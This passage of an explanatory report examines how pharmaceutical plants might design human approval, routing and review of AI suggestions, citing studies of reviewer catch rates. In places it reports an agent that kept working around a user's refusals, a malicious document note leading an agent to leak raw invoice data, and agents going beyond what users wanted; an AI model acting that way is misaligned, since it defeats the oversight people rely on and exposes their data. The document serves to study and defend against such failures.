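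A snapshot has the drawback of also preserving the facts as they stood when the agent stopped. In *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, approval sends the suspended action back for evaluation against the current policy and system state, and the action goes ahead only if it passes. The two designs are compatible, and a good approval step would restore the saved action unchanged and then check it against the current facts.

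Escalation sends the decision to a different person and lengthens the wait. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as suspending the work, registering the decision with a higher authority, and resuming only when that authority responds. In that architecture the authority can be another agent with wider permissions, which would not be acceptable for a decision reserved for the quality unit. The right person depends on the reason for escalating. If the cold-room reviewer escalates because she cannot find stability data, the case should go to a stability specialist rather than to her manager, who may be no better able to resolve it than she is.

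If nobody answers before the deadline, the software must not treat silence as consent. In *Faramesh*, the system denies any action that lacks a valid decision record. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their progress, makes "timed-out" a terminal state, which a task can never leave. Under such a rule, if a request expires on Saturday and the reviewer clicks "accept" on Monday, nothing happens, and the tool has to submit a new request based on Monday's facts.

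Taking no action when a suggestion expires is not always safe. If the suggestion was to release the vials, they stay where they are and no patient receives a bad one. But if it was to quarantine the tank, the tank stays in use, and if it was to class the deviation as critical, nobody notifies the regulators. The system should therefore alert a second person when a case expires, and urgent containment should not have to wait for approval.

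### Accept: one approval, one version

Suppose the cold-room reviewer opens the case at 9:00. The record lists one tank of solution, and the tool proposes "minor". At 9:05 the technician, checking the inventory, adds a second tank of a different product to the record. At 9:06 the reviewer, whose screen has not refreshed, accepts the suggestion. It is still "minor", but the eQMS now applies it to both tanks, although she approved it only for the first.

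To prevent this, the approval has to identify the exact version of the suggestion and its supporting evidence. A log entry with only the reviewer's name and the time is not enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that in practice changes if anything in the file does. The approval record holds the hash of the approved text, along with the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the policy in force. Just before acting, the software computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, it blocks the action and requires a new review.

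Such mismatches occur in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, since corrected, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested a widely used agent framework by changing such facts while an agent's request was waiting for approval. The framework carried out all 28 pending actions. An added check that compared each approval with the current facts just before the action blocked all 28.

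Stricter binding can cancel approvals unnecessarily. In the same tests, approvals were tied to the whole record, and some lapsed when a field the agent had never read was changed. If correcting the spelling of the technician's name cancels an approval, reviewers will soon learn to approve again without looking. The company has to decide which facts each type of decision depends on. For a severity class, these would include the product, temperature, duration and quantity affected.

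Bindschaedler and colleagues allow one approval to cover later cases only if the policy version is the same, the evidence matches exactly apart from trivial differences such as formatting, and the software writes a new record that points to the earlier human decision. They replayed old decisions from public datasets to see how often reuse would have agreed with what people actually did. For a writing assistant, reuse would have avoided 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions would have differed from the person's own. The software had matched cases on the preceding text and the type of prompt, which evidently left out much of what the writers cared about.

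This could go wrong in a plant's cold room. The three earlier excursions happened in the same room as the new one and lasted about as long. If the matching rule left out the product, the software would reuse the approved "minor" rating for a medicine that nobody had tested above 8 °C.

### Modify: the edited version is a new suggestion

If the reviewer instead changes the class to "major", her edit creates text that has not been checked. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the software saves hashes of the original, the change and the result, and confirms that applying the change to the original produces the result. Only the result can take effect, and any later alteration cancels the approval.

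The edited version should pass every check that the LLM's version had to pass. If a reviewer types "critical" by hand, the software should still check for the mandatory notice to regulators, because people also forget these notices.

Changing one field can also make others wrong. By the time the reviewer corrects the class, the tool may already have written a summary explaining why the event needs no root-cause investigation. *XFlow* tracks whether each derived value still matches the values it came from, so the software can mark the summary as out of date. Without this check, the reviewer can correct the class and still sign a summary based on the old one.

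Some changes need a second approver. Suppose a member of the quality unit receives a CAPA plan to replace the door gasket and rewrites it to replace the whole door. She is now the author of the main action, so under separation of duties somebody else should approve it. Correcting a date in the same plan would not make her an author. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave multi-person approval out of their design, so a company would have to add this rule itself. The company could list the fields in which any change is material, such as the root cause, the affected batches and the corrective action. A list is better than asking reviewers whether their own changes are material, because a busy reviewer could say no to avoid a second approval.

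If accepting a suggestion takes one signature and modifying it takes two, a reviewer with forty cases in the queue will accept many suggestions that contain small errors. A site could reduce this problem by requiring a second approver only when the reviewer lowers a severity class. Raising a case from "minor" to "major" would then take one signature, and a mistake in that direction leads to an unnecessary investigation.

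### Reject: a way forward without the tool

In the third version of the case, the reviewer notices that the tool has relied on the wrong medicine. The summary, the class and the proposed cause all draw on the earlier excursions, so she no longer trusts any of the draft and rejects all of it.

After a rejection, the eQMS must let someone do the work by hand. It could open an empty classification form, attach the technician's original description, and assign it to a senior colleague. A reviewer who can only generate another draft can postpone the tool's answer but cannot really refuse it.

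The reviewer should also record why she rejected an action. *Agent-First Tool API* returns the approver's reason to the agent in a structured form, which may improve the next attempt. *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (Chethan, 2026) describes a Siemens system that searches factory data for patterns such as a supplier whose parts fail unusually often. Reviewers approve, reject or defer each finding, and the software requires written notes for every rejection. Chethan says this discourages people from dismissing inconvenient findings by reflex and builds up a set of expert explanations that could train future software.

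The rule suits that system because the dangerous mistake there is to ignore a warning. When software suggests classing a deviation as "minor", however, the dangerous mistake is to accept the suggestion when it is wrong, and requiring a written explanation only for rejections makes that mistake easier. A better rule for deviations would require a short reason whenever a reviewer chooses the lower severity class, whether she accepts the suggestion or changes it.

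It is harder to specify how much a refusal covers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. One had been fixing a program with the coding agent Codex, in a mode where it was supposed to ask before acting, and had refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

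This is one person's recollection, and Salerno and colleagues note that an agent that continues after a refusal has not necessarily broken a rule. It may have found another method that the person would have been happy with. The interviewee complained that there was no way to tell. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Their example is the difference between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding it to do anything that requires the password.

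In the cold-room case, the reviewer might reject a suggestion to release the vials because nobody knows whether the solution is still good. An agent trying to clear the backlog could then propose to release half of them, or to reclassify the deviation so that release no longer needs her approval. Each proposal would be a new request with a new identifier, so making "rejected" a terminal state for the old request would not block it. The rejection has to apply to the aim of releasing the batch, for example through a rule that no step may move the batch towards release until a named person lifts the block.

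An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so someone who dislikes a rejection can run it again and send the new draft to a reviewer on the next shift. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of rejecting a bad suggestion, the chance that three in a row reject it is 0.7³, or about 34%. The software should link all attempts on a case and show each new reviewer the earlier rejections and the reasons for them.

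### Single steps, whole plans and bulk lists

An agent that handles a deviation may take a dozen steps. If it asks for approval at each one, every request can look harmless even though the steps together produce a result nobody would have allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request doesn't show that the file contains raw data.

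Eighty volunteers reviewed a series of such requests, half of them violations, in one of four formats. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 55% of the violations. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth format used the same facts as the log to explain what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. Participants approved 24% of the violations in this format, although the difference from the plain log was small enough to be chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly across the formats, from 92% with the first to 86% with the fourth.

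The volunteers were not quality professionals, and a decent tool would be wrong less than half the time. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who sees only the latest step lacks important information. The request to close the cold-room case should show that the deviation's classification is based on stability data for another product, even if the agent retrieved those data eight steps earlier.

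Approving a whole plan in advance, as already happens with CAPA plans, shows the reviewer how the steps fit together. But an agent's plan is a forecast, and its weak points are often in the conditions. A plan to "classify as minor if stability data support it" is reasonable, but approving it does not guarantee that the agent will find data on the right medicine. The software also has to detect when the agent departs from the plan. Bindschaedler and colleagues have it compare the agent's actual route with the validated one, and an approval given on one branch does not count on another.

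Another possibility is to approve the work in stages, so that each stage builds on something a reviewer has settled. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system at the data company Centific that turns clients' guideline documents into instructions for the people who label data. It has three phases:

1. A quality manager approves, edits or rejects the rules that the AI extracted from the document.
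2. The manager reviews gaps that the AI found by examining the approved rules, such as a situation that no rule covers. Resolving a gap can add a new rule.
3. Reviewers check examples that illustrate the final rules.

Later phases cannot bypass the approved rules or change them implicitly. This saves effort because nobody reviews examples of a rule that a manager has already rejected. The second phase also partly addresses the problem at Purolea, where the AI's documents omitted process validation and nobody noticed. In tests on 115 documents, SAGE flagged 1,040 possible gaps. But it looks for gaps in the rules it extracted, so it might miss a requirement that the client's document never mentioned.

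A deviation could go through similar stages, starting with the facts, then the class, then the cause and the CAPA. In the cold-room case, a reviewer who had to confirm which product was in the tank would have settled the decisive fact before anyone proposed a class. But in a staged process, an early mistake affects every later stage. In SAGE, the software automatically approved 71% of the rules based on scores, so later stages relied on many rules that no person had reviewed.

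Bulk lists save the most time. Chethan's system lets reviewers process several findings of low or medium severity together, which is sensible for minor matters if the software has assigned the right severity. If a company used bulk approval for deviations that an AI tool had classed as minor, a major deviation wrongly classed as minor would go to the list that gets the least attention. The tool from the packaging site rated every deviation low or medium, so it would have sent all of them to that list. Chethan's system ran on simulated data and does not handle CAPAs or provide regulated signatures, so it offers no evidence of how well bulk review works in a drug plant.

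Items on a list can also affect each other. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models each bundled two changes to the same record into a single request. The first change altered the record, so the approval of the second referred to an outdated version, but an ordinary framework still made the second change in all five cases. If a reviewer approves ten deviations at once and two concern the same batch, the software should recheck the second of those two after acting on the first.

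### Approval before or after the action

The discussion so far assumes that an action waits for a person's approval, but *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in that research preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error can spread and force a restart.

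Reviewing an action afterwards is reasonable if someone can easily undo it. Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve their strict checks for irreversible actions with effects outside the system, and accept that other actions may need no human review. In the cold-room case, the tank can be moved into quarantine before approval, because a reviewer who disagrees can release it an hour later. Discarding the solution, shipping the vials and sending a notice to a regulator should wait for approval.

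Correcting a severity class may not undo the effects of getting it wrong. Anyone with the right permissions can change the field from "minor" to "major" next month, but by then the plant may have filled the solution into vials, shipped them, and thrown away the worn gasket. A company that sorts actions by whether the software has an undo function would wrongly treat classification as reversible. It should ask what other people will do based on the class before anyone checks it.

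## Deciding which suggestions need a person

A company with an approval step still has to decide which suggestions to send to a person. At the illustrative site, sending every AI output could mean 8,000 reviews a year. The company can select suggestions by the risk of the activity, by the tool's confidence in each case, or by rules written in advance. Each method misses cases that another would catch, so it makes sense to combine them.

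### Routing by the risk of the activity

The simplest method puts each activity in a risk tier and treats everything in a tier alike. Rombach and colleagues would let software draft a deviation summary without review, but require a person to confirm a severity class that triggers a report to regulators. Most activities fall between these two.

Fuller guidance comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, describes three levels of oversight, using definitions from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI:

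- Human-in-the-loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: people intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation, for instance by checking the quality of its outputs.
- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's overall activity, including its legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

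A company can use human-in-command, human-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop oversight for the same tool. Managers are in command when they decide to install it, quality staff are on the loop when they check a sample of its work, and a reviewer is in the loop when approving a single case. The definition of human-in-the-loop requires only that a person be able to intervene, which is weaker than requiring a person's approval.

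CIOMS recommends monitoring in proportion to the potential impact of an undetected mistake. Software that looks for duplicate reports in a very large database will miss some, with little or no effect on patients. Late detection of a serious side effect in a widely used medicine is much rarer but could be a public health disaster. A deviation wrongly classified as minor is more likely to go undetected than one wrongly classified as major. A site could therefore put the two classifications in different tiers, even though the activity is the same.

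CIOMS says that some human oversight is always necessary and that a company with nobody in or on the loop of a process should justify this with a risk assessment. The working group expects review to be heavy at first and to decrease gradually as results support it. Review can also increase again. For example, if a tool that identifies serious cases starts to miss some, staff might check every case it labels non-serious until they understand the fault. The CIOMS report does not bind manufacturers, but EMA has called it an important foundation for future guidance on pharmacovigilance.

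When a site reduces review gradually, reviewers who accept every suggestion unread will appear to agree with the tool almost perfectly, and the site may conclude that it can review less. CIOMS suggests that experts examine sample outputs before a company reduces review, which helps if those experts form their own view before seeing the tool's output.

### What a review is worth

Tiers do not show how much review a given case deserves. A simple cost rule does, at least roughly. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss if an error takes effect, and *c* the cost of one review (the earlier formula used *c* for the catch rate). Accepting the suggestion unread costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* for errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

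*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version, *p* > *c*/*L*. This version dates back to work by Murphy in 1977 and assumes that the reviewer catches every error.

Suppose a review costs 40 euros, a wrong severity class costs 20,000 euros on average (*L*), and reviewers catch 70% of errors (*d*). Then *d* × *L* is 14,000 euros, and review saves money when the probability of an error, *p*, is above 40/14,000, or about 0.29%. The tool at the illustrative site is wrong 4% of the time, so a 40-euro review prevents 560 euros of losses on average. If reviewers caught only 5% of errors, review would break even. For a clumsy sentence in a summary, *L* might be 100 euros, and review at the 70%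 catch rate would save money only if *p* were above about 57%.

One confidence threshold cannot suit every field in a record. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds that the threshold should depend on the suggested answer if a miss costs more than a false alarm. For example, a suggestion of "minor" should go to a person at a lower chance of error than a suggestion of "major". When reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, the best policy is to review those with the highest expected saving first. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, a case with a 2% chance of losing 50,000 euros comes ahead of one with a 30% chance of losing 1,000 euros, because the expected savings are 700 and 210 euros before the cost of review.

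Reviewers can also replace a correct suggestion with a wrong one. If they raise 1% of correct "minor" ratings to "major", and each unnecessary investigation costs 2,000 euros, the break-even error rate rises from 0.29% to about 0.43%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* warns more generally that handing a group of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on those cases.

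Showing that a group of cases is safe to leave unreviewed takes a lot of evidence. If a site checks *n* independent cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit only if (1 − limit)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For a limit of 0.29%, that requires about 1,050 error-free cases, more than half of the illustrative site's deviations for a year. For 0.1%, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* puts the number at 2,995. Fifty excursions in the same cold room are not independent, so they would count as fewer than fifty cases.

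The weakest number here is the 20,000 euros. An average of 20,000 could mean that every error costs about that much, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the last costs 20 million because it injures patients. The rule gives the same result in both cases. A single sum also doesn't show who bears the losses. The company pays for review, while patients bear much of the harm and have no say in the estimate. A company that sets *L* too low will find that it needs less review, which saves it money.

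The financial-document framework estimates the cost of errors in money only where data support the estimate, and otherwise reports severity classes and event rates. It also sets a maximum error rate for each critical field, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. If no threshold meets all these limits within the available review time, the system does not qualify to run unreviewed, and the company may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. A drug plant could similarly cap how often its tool classifies major deviations as minor, and use the cost rule to decide what to review where the worst outcome is wasted work.

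### Routing by the tool's confidence

The cost rule needs a value of *p* for each case, and a tool's stated confidence may be a bad estimate of it. Conformal prediction avoids taking that confidence at face value by comparing each new case with the tool's record on old ones. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the common "split" version. Applied to severity classes, it would work as follows:

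1. Score past cases. The site takes 199 closed deviations that the tool did not learn from and whose correct class experts have confirmed. The tool gives each class a probability. The score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct class, so a high score means that the tool thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Take a cut-off. The site sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For an error target of 5%, the position is 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190, so the cut-off is the 190th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
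3. Apply it to a new case. Every class with a score of 0.80 or less stays on the list as plausible. This means every class to which the tool gives at least 20%.
4. Route the case. If one class is left, the suggestion passes. Otherwise the case goes to a person.

If the tool gives the cold-room deviation a 70% probability of being "minor", 27% "major" and 3% "critical", both "minor" and "major" remain as candidates, so a person decides. A 60% threshold on the top answer would have let the suggestion through without review.

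The method works because, if the new deviation comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions when ranked with theirs. It has a 190/200, or 95%, chance of being among the lowest 190, in which case the correct class is on the list. This holds for any kind of score, which partly answers Drapeau's objection that an LLM's word probabilities do not measure truth. But a poor score leaves several classes on most lists, so nearly everything goes to a person.

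A list can also be empty if the cut-off is strict and the tool gives no class a high probability. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats an empty list as a sign of novelty and a list of two as a sign of ambiguity. Someone experienced in classification can settle an ambiguous case, but a novel one should probably go to someone who can judge whether the tool is suitable for it. Draft Annex 22's "undecided" label would cover both kinds of case.

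The 95% guarantee is an average over cases, but Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that wrongly describe it as personalised to the individual. If 2% of a site's deviations are critical, the tool could leave "critical" off the list for every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The site could require 95% for critical deviations separately, but if it has 40 of them a year, it would need about five years to collect 199. Even the average is approximate for any one site, and with 199 past cases the true figure could easily be 92% or 98%.

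The guarantee also allows cases with a single plausible class to be wrong more than 5% of the time. A 5% error rate allows 50 errors in 1,000 deviations. If 400 of those deviations have several plausible classes and the correct one is always among them, all 50 errors are in the 600 that nobody reviews, an error rate of 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the correct rate for problems with two classes, and report that none of the earlier papers they discuss had used it. For the illustrative site, a 5% target would be pointless anyway, since its tool already picks the right class 96% of the time. A 1% target would move the cut-off to the 198th smallest score.

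Finally, the guarantee fails when new cases differ from old ones. A new medicine, a revised procedure or an unfamiliar site, like the packaging plant whose deviations a tool underrated, can break the assumption about ranks. In the cold-room case, the three similar excursions might well lead the tool to give "minor" 95%. Only one class would then be plausible, so no person would see the case. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that adjust the cut-off as errors are found, but few errors are found in cases that nobody checks. A site would need to review a random sample of those cases. Rombach and colleagues add that researchers have mostly used conformal prediction for offline process forecasts, and that connecting it to live approval decisions is still an open problem.

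### Scores from a second model

Another way to estimate quality is to have a second model grade the output. In SAGE, the system that turns clients' guidelines into instructions, an LLM judge scores each extracted rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clarity and completeness. The software approves the rule if its lowest score is at least 4, sends it to a person if the lowest is 2 or 3, and rejects it if the lowest is 1. A rule that the software inferred rather than found stated in the document always goes to a person.

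Using the lowest score is a good idea because high scores for clarity and organisation then cannot offset a low score for a rule that omits half the conditions. But Sedigin and colleagues use a weighted average for the finished documents. Documents that score 4.0 or more pass automatically, those from 3.5 up to 4.0 go to a person, and the software blocks and regenerates anything lower. If the four components had equal weights, a document could score 3 out of 5 for covering the approved rules and still pass with 5, 4 and 4 on the others.

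The bands look more precise than the evidence justifies. Sedigin and colleagues had no set of correct answers, so they chose the cut-offs on the same 120 documents that they used for evaluation. A domain expert inspected outputs from only 10 to 15 documents and found the scores consistent with human judgement. The system also uses people's approvals without edits to calibrate the judge, with the aim of reducing review over time. If reviewers gave some of those approvals without checking properly, the judge will learn to pass the errors they missed.

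### Rules written in advance

People can also settle some decisions in advance. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that checks rules in a fixed order. "Deny" rules come first and block dangerous actions. "Allow" rules then pass low-risk actions, and whatever is left goes to a person. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. At a drug plant, a deny rule could stop an agent from releasing a batch, and an allow rule could let it search old records. An action that nobody anticipated would go to a person.

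These rules are only as reliable as the labels they use. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had an LLM sort software tools by what they can do, such as sending or deleting, and simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending low-confidence labels to a person only reduced this to 11%, because the LLM was confident in many of its mistakes. For deviations, a rule such as "anything involving a sterile product goes to a person" should therefore use a field that staff fill in rather than an LLM's reading of the description.

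Yan also ran an experiment on how people use such rules, with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks, to the participant. The third group first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

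| Raw result | Approve every action | Automatic routing | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests shown per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching requests approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic routing. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment was not fully random because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

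Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled few actions automatically, and participants then approved most of the requests they received. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking anything useful, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". It is unclear why this group approved more of the requests it saw. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but the experiment cannot show that.

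Staff in a quality department know the work and would write narrower rules than these. They could still make the same mistake by filling a policy with "quality unit to decide" and calling it a risk-based approach, when the policy only moves the decision to a busy reviewer.

### Combining the three

The methods can be combined if each serves a separate purpose. Written rules apply first because they should hold regardless of a model's confidence. The risk tier then sets the default for cases the rules leave open. Confidence is considered last and, in a cautious design, can only add review. Rombach and colleagues would send a highly uncertain case to a person whatever its tier. Letting high confidence exempt a high-risk case from review would mean relying on the tool alone where its errors matter most.

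Suppose the plant in the cold-room case requires a person to classify any excursion involving a product without stability data above 8 °C. This rule applies even if the tool is 95% confident in "minor", provided that the eQMS reliably records which products have such data. Without the rule, the tool's confidence would give no reason to send the case to a person, but the risk tier still could, because a wrong "minor" is hard to detect later.

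### Fewer reviews or a person on every output

Those who favour fewer reviews point out that attention is limited. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint that the number of outputs multiplied by the time for a proper review must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a site has 8,000 outputs a year and each needs 15 minutes, it needs 2,000 hours of review. With 1,000 hours, it must skip half the outputs or spend half as long on each. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion cuts the hours allowed per application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Overloading reviewers also hides the tool's errors, because the organisation sees only the ones they catch. A site with a low catch rate will record few errors and may think its tool is excellent.

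Another reason, given by CIOMS, is that people are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones. Suppose reviewers at the illustrative site catch half of the 80 wrong severity classes when they review all 2,000 deviations. If a router instead sends them 500 deviations that include 60 of the 80 errors, the error rate in what they review rises from 4% to 12%, and reviewers have four times as long for each case. If their catch rate rises to 80%, they catch 48 errors instead of 40.

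Routing catches more errors than before only if the share of errors sent to people, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch, exceeds the old catch rate. If the router had sent people only half of the errors, even perfect reviewers could not have caught more than before. Reviewers also may not catch a larger share of the errors they see. In Yan's experiment, automatic routing removed eight harmless requests and kept every overreaching one, yet participants blocked slightly less overreach (53.9%) than those who saw everything (59.6%). The session was probably too short for fatigue to matter, so this is weak evidence about a full working day, but it shows that a better selection of cases doesn't automatically produce better decisions.

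The main argument for having a person review every output is accountability. A company cannot escape its duty by blaming the AI system, as *Flow-by-Flow* also accepts, and when an unreviewed error reaches a patient, no individual has judged that suggestion acceptable. FDA's demand that Purolea's quality unit clear every AI output reflects this view. There is also a practical argument, since a router can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and the errors it lets through are the least likely to be discovered.

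How much work full review adds depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool can be worth using under full review when checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as with copying a batch number from a form. In work that needs judgement, checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. To check the "minor" classification for the cold room properly, the reviewer has to find out which product was in the tank and look for its stability data, which is most of the work of making the classification. A site that insists on full review for such work should expect to save little time. If it saves a lot, reviewers are probably approving suggestions without properly checking them.

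GMP rules reserve some decisions for the quality unit, such as approving a batch record, and a person has to approve every one. Routing can then determine only how thorough each review is. A site might require the reviewer to open the source data for flagged cases and allow a quicker look at the rest. That is reasonable if the site's risk assessment uses a realistic estimate of the share of errors the quick look catches, which may be close to zero.

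## How often reviewers catch wrong suggestions

Researchers measure catch rates, mainly in software and medicine, by giving people AI suggestions that contain known errors and counting how many of the errors they catch. In the largest recent experiment, software testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. Doctors working with AI advice have usually caught between a fifth and a half of its errors, but radiologists whose only task was to find errors caught 80% or more.

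### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares people answering these requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier (another AI model) blocks actions it rates as dangerous and allows the rest.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

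The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and the fall between them may partly reflect who was in each group. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap.

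The classifier would have stopped 137 of the 143 commands that testers caught, and it blocked another 800 that testers approved. Testers did worst on the 116 commands that got past the classifier, catching only 6, or about 5%. These are the commands that companies often hope a human reviewer will catch. Using both checks would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

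Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to support making auto mode the default on most of its plans. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably lowered their catch rate, though real mistakes are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes too. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6% catch rate is for people answering routine requests, and careful review of a few important changes could catch much more.

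In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone is weak evidence of poor review, since most requests are probably harmless. Their response to plans is more informative, because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of this gap must arise because a user may reject a sound plan to get a different one. But Claude Code users evidently do push back when a request is infrequent and covers something they care about. A CAPA plan resembles those plans, while confirming a dozen fields of a deviation record one at a time is more like answering permission requests.

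### Doctors reviewing AI drafts and advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reviewing a deviation report, in which a doctor edits an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message and sends it. As Medical Economics reported in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors:

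- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

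Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each flawed draft and left the error in. An eQMS would record their responses as "modify", which looks like evidence of careful review.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

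Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. This gap understates the effect of wrong advice, because the flawed-advice group received it in only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Some of them never looked at the advice, so the figure for those who did was presumably lower. Everyone in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't measure how much it helped, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Better displays may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 trained physicians, those who also saw cues about the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

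In both trials the researchers wrote the errors themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) used wrong answers that an LLM had given. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the LLM's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

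According to the published counts, the LLM was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the physician had started with a wrong answer and never changed it to the right one. The catch rate calculated from these counts is therefore 31 of 92, or 34%, which is close to the result for patient messages.

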